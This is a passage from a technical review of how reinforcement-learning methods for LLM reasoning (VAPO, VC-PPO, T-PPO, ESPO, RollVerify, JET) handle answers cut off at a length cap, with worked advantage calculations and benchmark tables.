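It is less clear whether masking caused the gain at 64,000 tokens. Luo and colleagues compared the finished model with the one they started from, so any part of the training could explain the difference. Raising the cap to 32,000 tokens would probably have encouraged longer reasoning under any scoring rule. The Skywork team did compare training with and without masking, and found that a model trained with cut-offs scored as failures also kept its accuracy under a higher cap. Masking may help a model use more tokens, but it does not seem to be necessary.

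### Masking only some cut-off answers

In a controlled comparison, *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (March 2026) trained coding models with no masking, partial masking and full masking. Partial masking set the advantages to zero for only a fraction of the cut-off answers. More masking made answers grow faster and settle closer to the cap, as expected from the calculation above. Masking 30% of the cut-off answers made length grow about as fast as masking all of them. Masking also made the variety of the model's answers fall faster.

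Performance under heavy masking rose quickly, peaked early and then declined. With less masking, the model improved for longer and reached a higher peak. This is better evidence for kalomaze's concern than Open-R1, because the experiment varied the amount of masking. It may also explain why the evidence on masking conflicts. A short run, or one that stops at its best checkpoint, could show the early gain, while a longer run would show the decline.

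Conditional masking gave the best results, with more stable training and higher final performance than full masking or no masking. It masks a cut-off answer only if the grader has not found it incorrect and the text does not repeat itself. Other cut-off answers stay in the loss with whatever reward they earned. The experiment covers only coding, where a grader can sometimes judge a program in an unfinished response. In maths, an answer cut off before its final line gives the grader nothing to check, so only the repetition test would apply.

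Conditional masking is a small step towards valuing each cut-off answer separately. A looping answer gets the failure score, which is about right, and a coherent one gets the baseline. The rule could have penalised the gibberish in Open-R1's log if its repetition test had caught it. It could not distinguish a coherent answer with a 95% chance of success from one in the same group with a 55% chance, because both would pass the tests.

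## VAPO: bringing a learned critic back

A learned critic could, in principle, distinguish between the two coherent cut-off answers that conditional masking treats alike, because it estimates a separate value for each. In April 2025, a month after DAPO, ByteDance Seed published *VAPO*, a version of PPO that brings the critic back for long reasoning. The paper argues that methods with a critic have a higher performance ceiling than critic-free ones if the critic is trained well. A critic can estimate how much each step helped or hurt, which matters when one mistake can ruin a long solution. Its estimates are also less noisy than a single final score, and what it learns from one answer can carry over to others.

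Training the critic well is the hard part, since plain PPO scored only 5% on AIME 2024 in the same paper. Many of VAPO's fixes come from VC-PPO, which members of the same team had introduced a month earlier in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025). That paper diagnosed the failure and proposed the first two fixes that VAPO uses.

### Why plain PPO failed on long reasoning

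When Yuan and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with ordinary PPO, its responses soon became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The grader scored only the final answer, regardless of the response's length, so the researchers looked for the cause in the advantages.

Yuan and colleagues traced the shortening to how the critic is initialized. PPO for language models commonly starts the critic as a copy of a reward model, since both output a score for a text. But a reward model is trained to score only finished answers. Given half an answer, it tends to output a low score because the text is incomplete, whereas a critic should predict the final score. The copied critic's values therefore rise as an answer gets longer, regardless of the quality of the reasoning, and each increase produces a positive one-step error. Yuan and colleagues measured an upward bias in the advantages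 that was largest for the earliest tokens, and they attribute the shortening to this bias.

The usual setting of $\lambda = 0.95$ made the problem worse. It comes from simulated robots and games, where rewards arrive throughout. A maths answer has one reward at the end, and 100 tokens earlier its weight in the advantage is only $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$. Suppose the critic's value rises by 0.001 per token just because the text is becoming more complete. The next 20 or so errors then add about 0.02 to each token's advantage. If the answer is wrong and the final error is −1, a token 100 places from the end loses only 0.006. Its advantage is about +0.014, so training reinforces that token even though the answer is wrong.

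### Repairing the critic

Before VC-PPO starts updating the policy, it samples answers from the frozen policy and fits the critic to the returns those answers earned. The critic's loss falls quickly at first, as its predictions move into the right range, and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the slow phase as the critic learning which tokens help. This phase seems to matter, since accuracy on AIME after 100 steps of reinforcement learning was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining and 30.1% with 100. It was 25.1% with 150, possibly because the critic had begun to overfit. With a pretrained critic, answer length no longer collapsed.

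VC-PPO also uses separate lambdas for the critic and the policy. The critic's targets use $\lambda = 1$, so the final score counts fully in the first token's target. With a lower $\lambda$, the targets would consist largely of the critic's own earlier predictions. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) shows that such targets can be misleading. Explained variance is 1 when predictions match the targets perfectly and 0 when they do no better than a constant. In the paper, it rose to nearly 1 on these targets while training was still unstable.

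The policy keeps a lower $\lambda$ to limit noise. In VC-PPO's tests with a context of 8,000 tokens, AIME accuracy was 34.3% with a policy $\lambda$ of 0.9, 41.3% with 0.95, 41.9% with 0.99 and 29.4% with 1. Relying partly on the critic therefore raised accuracy by up to 12.5 points, whereas Ahmadian and colleagues had found the opposite on preference data. Any value function can serve as the baseline without biasing the policy gradient, but the later values used in bootstrapping can add bias. Yuan and colleagues therefore go too far in claiming that any value function can be used here without adding bias.

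VAPO's own addition is a policy $\lambda$ that depends on the length $l$ of the answer. The weights $1, \lambda, \lambda^2, \dots$ add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is roughly the number of future errors that count towards an advantage. VAPO sets this number to a fixed share $\alpha$ of the answer:

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda} = \alpha l \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

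With $\alpha = 0.05$, a 1,000-token answer gets $\lambda = 0.98$ and a window of 50 tokens, while a 10,000-token answer gets $\lambda = 0.998$ and a window of 500.

Even with the longer window, the final score has almost no direct effect on the training signal at the start of a long answer. Wei and colleagues show that the weight of the full return at the first token approaches $e^{-1/\alpha}$ for long answers. With VAPO's setting, this is $e^{-20}$, or about two billionths, and the weight exceeds 1% only in about the last quarter of the answer. The training signal for early tokens therefore comes almost entirely from changes in the critic's predictions, which may explain why VAPO depends so heavily on a good critic.

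### Results on AIME 2024

The VAPO paper trained Qwen2.5-32B, the model DAPO used, and measured accuracy over 32 attempts per problem. It then removed each change in turn.

| Method | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5 |
| DAPO | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate lambdas | 33 |
| VAPO without length-adaptive lambda | 45 |
| VAPO without Clip-Higher | 46 |
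| VAPO without token-level loss | 53 |
| VAPO without extra imitation of right answers | 54 |
| VAPO without group sampling | 55 |

VAPO reached DAPO's score in 60% of the training steps DAPO needed, and three runs all peaked at 60 or 61. The repairs to the critic matter most. The drops in score from removing each change add up to 123 points, but the whole gain over plain PPO is 55, so the changes must depend on one another and the drops can't be read as separate contributions. Without a pretrained critic, for example, the other six changes add only about six points.

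VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO doesn't isolate the value of a critic, because VAPO also trains the model to imitate its own correct answers. DAPO doesn't do this, and removing it lowers VAPO's score by six points. The paper doesn't test VAPO with the critic replaced by a group mean and everything else unchanged. VAPO also keeps GRPO's group sampling, with 16 answers to each of 512 prompts instead of one answer to each of 8,192. A method with a critic doesn't need groups, but the contrast between right and wrong answers to the same problem seems to help.

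*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that ByteDance has since used VAPO to train large mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network processes each token.

### What a critic learns under a length cap

VAPO's critic lets it bootstrap inside an answer, where the next token exists and the critic can estimate the value of the text up to and including that token. At a cut-off, VAPO would bootstrap only if the code used the critic's value $V(s_l)$ there instead of 0.

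*VAPO* does not mention a length cap or explain how it scores an answer that reaches one. verl announced in April 2025 that an open-source recipe was in preparation, but no public release seems to have followed. The available details suggest that VAPO scores a cut-off answer as a failure. It borrows Clip-Higher and the token-level loss from DAPO, but its list of changes includes neither masking nor the graded length penalty. In VC-PPO, the grader scores only the final answer, giving 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. An answer cut off in the middle of its reasoning has no final answer to score, so it presumably gets −1. VC-PPO's target for the critic is the sum of the rewards received, with no term for an unfinished answer.

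Later critic-based work follows the same pattern. Qi and colleagues cap answers at 12,000 or 24,000 tokens, and *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) caps them at 8,192. Both papers define the value after the last token as 0, with no exception for answers that hit the cap. Li, Yan and colleagues also trained a critic on FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid to a goal without falling into holes, and scored a run that reached the step limit as 0, the same as a fall.

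If cut-offs count as failures, an accurate critic learns to account for the length cap, since the length of the text so far determines how much room remains. With a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the correct value at any point is $fq$, where $f$ is the chance of finishing in time and $q$ is the chance that a finished answer is right.

Suppose the cap is 16,000 tokens and $q$ is 0.75 throughout an answer. $f$ is 0.8 until token 12,000, then falls steadily to 0 at the cap because the model keeps reasoning and never finishes. The table gives the critic's value and the advantage of the next token, with $\lambda = 1$ and with VAPO's $\lambda$, which is 0.99875 for an answer of this length.

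| Tokens written | Critic's value | Advantage, $\lambda = 1$ | Advantage, VAPO's $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.00 |
| 11,000 | 0.60 | −0.60 | −0.03 |
| 12,000 | 0.60 | −0.60 | −0.12 |
| 14,000 | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.11 |
| 15,000 | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.09 |

GRPO would give every token of this answer the same penalty. VAPO's $\lambda$ gives the first 10,000 tokens almost no penalty and penalises the stretch where the chance of finishing shrinks. This is sensible if the cap is real, since the early reasoning was promising and the mistake was failing to finish in time. With the critic, the model also learns when to guess. At 15,000 tokens, stopping to guess has a positive advantage on average if the guess has more than a 15% chance of being right. The same rule, $p > fq$, applied to failure scoring without a critic, but here the critic estimates $fq$ at each point in the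 answer.

If the cap exists only for training, the same critic is wrong at the cap, where bootstrapping would use its value. The answer in the example would have a continuation value of 0.75 if it could run on, but the critic's value at the cap is close to 0 because it has learned to predict the failure score. Changing the code to bootstrap from $V(s_l)$ would therefore make little difference. With VC-PPO's scores of 1 and −1, the value would fall towards −1, and bootstrapping would again reproduce the failure score.

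Correcting the critic's targets is harder for text than for Pardo and colleagues' robots. A robot may be in the same posture at step 10 and step 300, and without a clock in the critic's input the two count as the same state, so one episode can show what would have followed the cut-off in another. For text, the critic's input includes everything from the prompt onward, which reveals the answer's length. Under a fixed cap of 16,000 tokens, no training answer continues past that point, so the critic would have to extrapolate from answers that finished earlier or be trained on some that were allowed to run past the cap.

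The table assumes an accurate critic, but a real critic may learn only part of this decline. Neither ByteDance paper reports the critic's values near the cap.

### Critiques of VAPO and a test of its critic

Two theoretical papers with the same title question how accurate VAPO's critic can be. Shao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ask in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* whether a critic can generalise across the huge number of possible partial solutions, and whether its errors build up during training. These are fair questions, but the paper carries little weight because it has no proofs or experiments to answer them and gets basic facts wrong, such as describing GRPO as "Gradient Regularized Policy Optimization".

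Shao and Cheng (2025), in a second paper titled *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO*, argue more specifically that a critic trained on a single final score mostly learns the overall chance of success, which one early token changes very little. They add that neural networks tend to learn smooth functions, so a critic may blur the sudden drop in value when one logical error ruins a proof. This paper has no experiments either, and it wrongly claims that under the length-adaptive rule, the advantages for long answers come close to using the full return because $\lambda$ approaches 1. The extra tokens offset the increase in $\lambda$, so the final reward's weight at the first token stays near two billionths.

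An experiment has since supported the prediction about smoothing. Li, Yan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with PPO and took 64 of its answers. At 19 points in each answer, they sampled 128 to 256 continuations to estimate the true chance of success. These estimates often changed sharply from one point to the next, while the critic's predictions stayed almost flat and sometimes moved the other way. Each continuation could run to 8,192 new tokens, whereas training had capped whole answers at that length. The estimates for late points therefore reflect a looser limit than the one the critic was trained under, but this can't explain sharp changes early in an answer.

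Part of the cause lies in the targets that VC-PPO and VAPO recommend. With $\lambda = 1$, every token in an answer has the same target, the final score $R$. The critic's loss over the $T$ tokens of an answer then splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(v_t - \bar v)^2$$

where $v_t$ is the prediction at token $t$ and $\bar v$ is the average prediction. The second part penalises any variation within the answer. With unlimited data, the true value would still give the lowest loss. With one sampled ending for each answer, a flat line is an easy way to keep the loss down.

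A flat critic would also help little when a rollout is cut off. If $V(s_l)$ and $V(s_t)$ are nearly equal, the bootstrapped advantage $V(s_l) - V(s_t)$ is close to zero for every token, much as it is when GRPO uses one value for the whole answer.

Li, Yan and colleagues reduced the problem by training the critic at only three points in each answer, at 30%, 60% and 90% of its length. This lowered the error in how values varied within an answer by 36%, 11% and 21% at those points. For answers of at least 6,144 tokens, they added a point at 95%, which raised average accuracy on seven maths tests from 44.1% to 45.6% and greatly reduced repetition. A critic may therefore need explicit training near the end of long answers, where cut-offs happen.

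### Critics and group baselines in later comparisons

Other groups have found much smaller gains from a critic than ByteDance did. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) ran VC-PPO and GRPO with three random seeds each. VC-PPO averaged 50.9% across six maths tests, and GRPO averaged 50.0%. Each method's three runs had averages less than a point apart. The paper's own critic did clearly better than both. *VASPO* (2026) describes this critic as reasoning about a half-written answer before predicting its value.

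| Comparison | With a critic | Group baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, AIME 2024, 16,000-token context | 48.8 (VC-PPO) | 38.9 (GRPO) |
| *VAPO*, AIME 2024 | 60 (VAPO) | 50 (DAPO) |
| *Bringing Value Models Back*, six maths tests | 50.9 (VC-PPO) | 50.0 (GRPO) |
| Li, Yan and colleagues, 4 billion parameters, seven maths tests | 37.6 (PPO), 45.6 (sparse critic) | 39.3 (GRPO) |
| Li, Yan and colleagues, 8 billion parameters, seven maths tests | 48.5 (PPO), 50.5 (sparse critic) | 47.9 (GRPO) |

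The rows use different models and tests, so only the gaps are roughly comparable. Plain PPO performs about as well as GRPO in the recent work, and an improved critic adds two to six points.

Small choices in training a critic can decide the outcome. *T1* reports that doubling the critic's learning rate, from 10 to 20 times the policy's, raised the critic's explained variance from −39 to +0.11 in early runs. At −39, the critic's errors had 40 times the variance of the returns it was meant to predict. *EasyPPO* (2026) also focuses on stabilising the critic, and its rewards on coding problems kept rising as the critic's predictions improved.

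Qi and colleagues tested VAPO's recipe more directly. Their baseline used separate lambdas, full-return targets, a critic warm-up and the length-adaptive rule. On one 30-billion-parameter model, its AIME 2025 accuracy stopped improving after the first 100 steps. They then restricted the critic's output to the range of possible rewards, since a chance of success can't be above 1 or below 0. They also stopped rescaling advantages to a fixed spread in each batch, because rescaling magnifies noise once few real differences remain. With these changes and one answer per prompt, the method matched or beat a group baseline that used 16 answers per prompt and the same total number of answers. In their initial tests, they set $\alpha$ to 0.4, which gives the final reward a weight of about 8% at the first token.

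Wei and colleagues' results also favour relying less on the critic than VAPO does. In their maths experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points when each update used only 4 or 16 answers. With 1,024 or more, GRPO beat PPO with $\alpha = 0.1$ and roughly tied with PPO with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1.5$. Larger batches average out GRPO's noise but not the critic's bias. VAPO's $\alpha$ of 0.05 relies on the critic more than any setting they tried, though its updates used 512 answers, fewer than in the runs where GRPO beat PPO.

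The overhead of a critic is difficult to compare across this work. Qi and colleagues matched the number of answers, and they acknowledge that this leaves out the critic's extra memory and computation. That overhead matters less when generating answers takes most of the compute. In Wei and colleagues' command-line tasks, generation took about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU time, so a critic that reduces the number of rollouts needed can save more GPU time than it uses.

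## T-PPO: learning from unfinished answers with a critic

In June 2025, two months after *VAPO*, ByteDance Seed published *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (T-PPO), which aims to speed up training by updating the policy on answers the model has not finished writing. Ordinary PPO waits for every answer in a batch to end, so a few very long answers leave much of the hardware idle. T-PPO stops generation after a window of 8,000 tokens, updates the policy, and lets the unfinished answers resume in the next step, up to 24,000 tokens in all. New prompts replace finished answers to keep the batch the same size.

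An answer of 20,000 tokens therefore takes three steps, and the policy trains on each part once, in the step that produced it. The answer gets a score only in the third step, so in the first two the policy has to learn from the critic's estimate of that score. A critic-free method can also pause and resume an answer, but it can't learn from the answer until the answer is finished.

### The advantage at the edge of a window

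Let the window end at state $s_l$, just after the model writes token $a_{l-1}$. No reward arrives there, so with $\gamma = 1$ the last one-step error is

$$\delta_{l-1} = V(s_l) - V(s_{l-1})$$

T-PPO assumes that a single token hardly changes the value and sets $V(s_l) = V(s_{l-1})$, which makes this error zero. It then adds up the errors as GAE does, stopping at the edge of the window. With $\lambda = 1$, the values in the middle cancel and leave

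$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k=t}^{l-1} \delta_k = V(s_{l-1}) - V(s_t)$$

This is the bootstrapped advantage for a truncated rollout, but with the critic's value taken one token before the cut. The paper calls the method Extended GAE. If the critic's values are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.75 up to the cut, ordinary bootstrapping gives the first token an advantage of +0.15, and Extended GAE gives it +0.10. Over 8,000 tokens, the change in value from one token rarely matters. The method also doesn't need to assume that the value stays the same over the last token, since $s_l$ is just the text written so far and the critic could evaluate it directly.

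The experiments used $\lambda = 0.95$, which changes the result considerably. If the critic's value stays at 0.70 through the last part of a window, bootstrapping gives every token there an advantage of zero. The table compares this with scoring the cut as a failure, with a return of 0.

| Tokens before the last one | Bootstrapped | Scored 0, $\lambda = 0.95$ | Scored 0, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
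| 0 | 0 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.42 | −0.70 |
| 50 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.70 |
| 100 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.70 |

With $\lambda = 0.95$, the weight of the last error drops below 1% about 90 tokens before the cut. How the cut is handled therefore directly affects only about 1% of a full window. A penalty there could still do damage, because most other tokens have advantages close to zero.

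The cut barely affects the other 99% of the window because $\lambda$ gives the end of the answer almost no weight there, whether or not the answer finishes. At the first token of an 8,000-token answer, the weight of the observed return is about $10^{-178}$. In the most critic-reliant setting that Wei and colleagues tried, it was about 0.00005.

Nearly all of the training signal T-PPO gives a token therefore comes from changes in the critic's value estimates over the next hundred tokens. If the critic's value rises by 0.20 when the model finds the key step of a proof, the token ten places earlier gets +0.12 and the token a hundred places earlier gets +0.001. With $\lambda = 1$, every earlier token in an unfinished window would get the full +0.20 from that rise.

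### Training the critic on finished answers

T-PPO trains the critic only on answers that have ended, using the final score as the target for every token, so the critic's targets never treat the edge of a window as a failure. A critic like VAPO's learns to predict failure near a fixed length cap and gets no training data from beyond it. T-PPO's critic trains on answers that ran past 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, so its value at those points can reflect the chance of eventual success.

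The T-PPO paper's claim that this completely eliminates persistent bias in the critic is too strong. Successive versions of the policy write different parts of a long answer, so its score doesn't exactly represent what the current policy would achieve. The critic also trains on short answers first, and after the first step it has trained on none longer than 8,000 tokens. Both effects should be small if the policy changes slowly.

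T-PPO does not retrain the policy on the early tokens when the score arrives. If the critic overvalued an opening that led to a wrong answer, the policy has already trained on that mistake. The score corrects the critic, which helps the policy only when it generates something similar again.

As a second safeguard, training can leave the newest tokens of an unfinished answer out of the policy update. The T-PPO paper justifies this by the possibly high variance of their advantages but does not specify how many tokens to drop. Bias seems the more likely problem, because these advantages sum fewer errors and depend heavily on the critic's value at one point. GAE is a weighted mix of estimates that look one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on. With ten errors left before the cut, 63% of the weight falls on the longest estimate. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026)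 proposes rescaling the weights over the lengths available in the data, which would reduce that share to about 8%. Dropping the last 90 tokens would be simpler and would discard about 1% of a full window.

### Accuracy and training time

ByteDance Seed trained Qwen2.5-32B, the base model of DAPO and VAPO, and measured accuracy on AIME 2024 over 32 attempts per problem.

| Method | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) |
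|---|---|
| DAPO | 50 |
| PPO-EWMA | 52 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| T-PPO | 62 |

T-PPO matched PPO with 20,000-token answers in 60% less wall-clock time. The window is a third of the maximum length, so the paper estimated a speed-up of about 3 times, but the measured speed-up was up to 2.5 times. PPO-EWMA, an asynchronous version of PPO, took about as long per step as T-PPO but needed 11,200 steps to converge instead of 6,720.

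These are ByteDance's own runs on one base model and one benchmark, and no outside group seems to have published a replication. The two-point gain on AIME 2024 is less than one problem out of 30. The speed-up is easier to believe than the gain in accuracy, because it follows from how the method schedules its work.

The settings are also puzzling. T-PPO started its critic from a reward model and fixed $\lambda$ at 0.95, the two choices that Yuan and colleagues had blamed for PPO's collapse on long reasoning. The paper doesn't mention critic pretraining, VAPO's most important repair, but it says its settings were similar to VAPO's, so the team may have pretrained the critic too. The paper also doesn't compare bootstrapping at the window's edge with masking unfinished answers or scoring them as failures, so we can't tell how much bootstrapping contributed to the result of 62.

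### Answers that reach 24,000 tokens

T-PPO bootstraps at the edge of a window but has no such rule for the final cap of 24,000 tokens. An answer that reaches the cap in the middle of its reasoning presumably counts as finished and scores 0 because it has no correct final answer. The critic would then learn to expect failure near the cap, as VAPO's probably does near its own. T-PPO would still score cut-off answers as failures, but at a length that fewer answers reach.

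Dropping cut-off answers from the critic's training instead is risky. *EasyPPO* trained a 9-billion-parameter model on coding problems with a cap of 32,768 tokens. When it left cut-off answers out of both the policy update and the critic's training, the reward among finished answers rose while the share of cut-off answers approached 100%. In GRPO, masking cut-off answers and recomputing the baseline has the same flaw.

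Keeping the cut-off answers in both the policy and critic updates led to repeated collapses in reward. The best of the three runs left them out of the policy update but still trained the critic on them. The critic's baseline then includes the failures, so a typical finished answer scores above it and the policy still learns to finish. T-PPO differs because the policy has already trained on the early windows of an answer by the time the answer reaches the cap.

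### Whether critics can follow an answer's progress

Since T-PPO relies on changes in the critic's value over short stretches, the critic has to get at least their direction right. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this for ordinary PPO critics in *TPPO*, which is a different method from T-PPO. Like Li, Yan and colleagues, they estimated the true chance of success from sampled continuations, then checked whether the critic's value moved in the same direction between neighbouring points. It did so 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, about what random guessing would achieve. In one answer, when the model wrongly claimed that an equation had a single solution, the estimated chance of success fell by 0.99 but the critic's value rose by 0.04.

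Wang and colleagues' remedy is a critic that adds up a contribution from each token. With a fixed policy, it got the direction of change right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard critic trained with the same loss. Despite this small difference, the method beat PPO by 7.0 and 8.4 points on two base models. The direction test may understate how useful a critic is because it counts tiny changes the same as large ones.

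Critics used to train agents have a related weakness. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) measured how well PPO critics rank alternative actions in two simulated environments, and found accuracy close to random when the end of the task was far away. An answer cut at 8,000 tokens can have another 16,000 left to generate. T-PPO could hardly have reached 62% with a critic no better than chance, but the T-PPO paper does not report the critic's accuracy.

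### ESPO: stopping an answer because the critic rates it poorly

A critic can also decide when to cut an answer off. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ESPO*, stop answers that seem to have gone wrong, to save the tokens that would follow. At each token, the method compares the log-probability of the token the model chose with that of its most likely token. It keeps a running average of this gap, after normalising it, and stops the answer when

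$$z_t > \beta \cdot \max\big(V(s_t),\, 0.2\big)$$

where $z_t$ is the running average and $\beta$ is a multiplier that training adjusts to stop about a quarter of the answers. An answer with a value of 0.8 can deviate four times as far as one with a value of 0.2 before the rule stops it.

The stopped answer then scores −1, with no bootstrapping. If the critic's value at that point is 0.2, the last error is −1 − 0.2 = −1.2, whereas T-PPO would make it zero. Li, Zhou and colleagues cite Pardo and colleagues for the distinction between truncation and termination, but do not follow that paper's advice to bootstrap when a stop exists only in training, as ESPO's does.

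The failure score is a reasonable approximation if the rule stops answers that would have failed anyway. To check, the ESPO team let stopped answers continue and found that 2.7% of all answers had been stopped but would have been correct. Since the rule stopped a quarter of answers, roughly one in nine of those it stopped would have been correct. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024 for a 7-billion-parameter model with parts of the method changed.

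| Method | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO without early stopping | 45.3 |
| ESPO | 46.3 |
| ESPO without critic warm-up | 44.2 |
| ESPO without the failure penalty | 43.7 |
| Stopping on low value alone | 44.0 |
| Stopping on unlikely tokens alone | 44.8 |
| Stopping at random, at the same rate | 42.4 |

ESPO used 22% fewer tokens than PPO, but its one-point lead on this test could be due to chance. The random stops are more informative because they are ordinary interruptions, unrelated to the quality of the answer. Scoring them as failures left the model about three points below PPO with no early stopping. The critic's value was not a good enough signal by itself, since stopping on it alone also did worse than not stopping early.

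### Bootstrapping at a cut-off since T-PPO

Recent papers on agents handle unfinished runs differently. *T2SPO* (2026) bootstraps from its critic when a run stops early. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (Beechey, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) instead holds unfinished runs back until they are complete, to avoid bias from bootstrapping.

The closest successor to T-PPO for maths is the method in *Unlocking the Critic*. Li, Li and colleagues freeze a trained critic and take its value at the last token, correct it for length, and round it to 0 or 1. They use the result as the reward for every answer, finished or not. Without the correction and rounding, an unfinished answer would get the same advantage as in T-PPO with $\lambda = 1$.

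With a cap of 4,096 tokens, about half of every batch stayed unfinished throughout training. Training with the frozen critic's guesses gave an average accuracy of 47.6% over the run on two maths tests, measured with a limit of 12,288 tokens. PPO with the same cap and real scores, where unfinished answers counted as failures, did about as well, averaging 46.6%. PPO with a cap of 5,120 tokens did slightly better than either, averaging 48.3%. At the shorter cap, the frozen critic also cut computation from 327 GPU-hours to 264, not counting the roughly 560,000 scored answers used to prepare the policy and critic.

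The correction and the rounding were essential because the critic gave longer answers lower values, even among answers to the same problem with the same result. When Li, Li and colleagues used the raw value as the reward, the policy learned to write shorter answers, and their length fell by 73% within 100 steps. T-PPO is better protected against this because its critic keeps learning from real scores, and most answers eventually receive one.

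The frozen critic did not work at a cap of 1,024 tokens. Only 0.7% of answers finished, and only 21% of the answers classified as successes were correct, compared with about 89% at caps of 5,120 tokens and above. In a training run at the 1,024-token cap, the share of training problems solved rose from 5.5% to 19.3%, but test accuracy fell from 49.1% to 39.1%. That run used the critic's raw value as its reward, so the bias against long answers may have added to the fall in test accuracy.

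## Recovering the missing return without a critic: resuming, forcing an answer, sampling continuations

The frozen critic failed at 1,024 tokens because it had to predict endings from very little text. Critic-free methods have no way to make that prediction, but the model can still continue a half-written answer. Researchers obtain a score by letting the answer finish in a later training step, making the model answer immediately, or sampling several endings and averaging their scores. Each approach grades a completed answer instead of predicting its score. However, not all of these grades measure the continuation value, and some approaches use many more tokens than others.

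### Resuming the answer in a later step

Generating rollouts takes most of the time in a training step, from about 70% to over 90% in measurements collected by Gholipour and colleagues. Pausing the longest answers, as T-PPO does, can therefore save a lot of time.

*Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model built with this technique, known as partial rollouts. The method uses no value function, so it is critic-free. According to a summary on the investment platform Longport, each answer may use up to a fixed number of tokens in one training step. If it needs more, the system stores the unfinished text and continues it in a later step, while other machines work on new, shorter answers.

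With a budget of 8,000 tokens per step, an answer of 20,000 tokens takes three steps, as in T-PPO. Without a critic, though, the answer doesn't contribute to the loss until it is finished and scored. The score is then based on the actual ending, not on an estimate that could be wrong. Resuming doesn't remove the overall length limit, so an answer that fills the model's whole context still stops without a return.

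Another problem with the delay is that the model changes with every update, so three different versions generated the 20,000 tokens. Gholipour and colleagues call the gap between the version that generated a text and the version being trained "policy lag". The policy gradient assumes that there is no gap, but GRPO's ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ can correct for a small one, token by token.

That correction covers the choice of each token but not the text that led up to it. If the current model would no longer write the opening, it would rarely reach the later tokens. A full correction also multiplies in the ratios of all the earlier tokens, and the product can quickly become extreme. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely under the current model, the product is about 21,000.

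*RollVerify* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harm old text does when training Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on DAPO's maths problems, using a context of 32,000 tokens. The table gives average accuracy on four maths tests.

| Treatment of long answers | Average accuracy (%) | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| Finish every answer in one step | 57.3 | 98.1 |
| Resume, with no further correction | 45.9 | 51.6 |
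| Resume, but discard answers more than one update old | 49.6 | 64.5 |
| Resume, with one ratio for the whole answer (GSPO) | 55.2 | 51.8 |
| RollVerify | 57.2 | 57.5 |

Plain resuming nearly halved the cost but lowered accuracy by 11 points, even though every answer in the update had a real score. During training, the model's output became uncontrollably varied, and reward and answer length fell. Accuracy dropped from 40.3% to 23.7% on AIME 2024 but only from 78.0% to 73.2% on MATH-500. Policy lag would produce this difference, because harder problems need longer answers, which span more updates.

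Discarding old answers helped only a little. The oldest answers tend to be the longest, so this filter resembles masking and wastes the work that resuming should save. Changing the loss to GSPO worked better, recovering about nine of the 11 points with almost no extra compute.

RollVerify checks the stored text after each update and removes the parts that no longer fit the model. For every token it computes

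$$D_t = \left|\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)} - 1\right|$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version that wrote the token. It treats the text from each training step as one segment and drops everything from the first segment whose average $D_t$ reaches 0.01. In the text that remains, it drops everything from the first token with a $D_t$ of 2 or more. The current model then writes a new continuation from there. In the experiment, about 83% of the stored tokens passed both tests.

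Only tokens that have become at least three times as likely as before can fail the token test, because a ratio can't fall below 0 and $D_t$ is therefore at most 1 for a token that has become less likely. PPO's clipping does not limit such high ratios when the advantage is negative, so in a wrong answer one of these tokens would push the model at least three times as hard as usual. This may be why removing them raised average accuracy from 53.9% to 57.4%.

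RollVerify saves more compute when answers are longer. It cut compute from 16.6 GPU-days to 15.1 with a context of 8,000 tokens, and from 261 to 137 with 64,000. The savings shrink as training goes on. After about 400 of the 500 steps, much less of the stored text passed the tests, so RollVerify goes back to finishing every answer in one step once the share that passes falls below half. Nearly all of the evidence comes from maths, and Yao and colleagues leave agent tasks to later work.

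### Forcing an answer at the cut

A quicker way to get a score is to add a short instruction at the cut-off, telling the model to stop reasoning and give its final answer. Han and colleagues use this technique in a training method called Just-Enough Thinking (JET). For each problem, the model writes three full answers. JET cuts the reasoning of each at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and, at each cut, adds a sentence saying that the model has enough information to answer. The nine forced answers and the three full ones form a group of 12, which JET grades and trains on as DAPO would, with a bonus for short correct answers.

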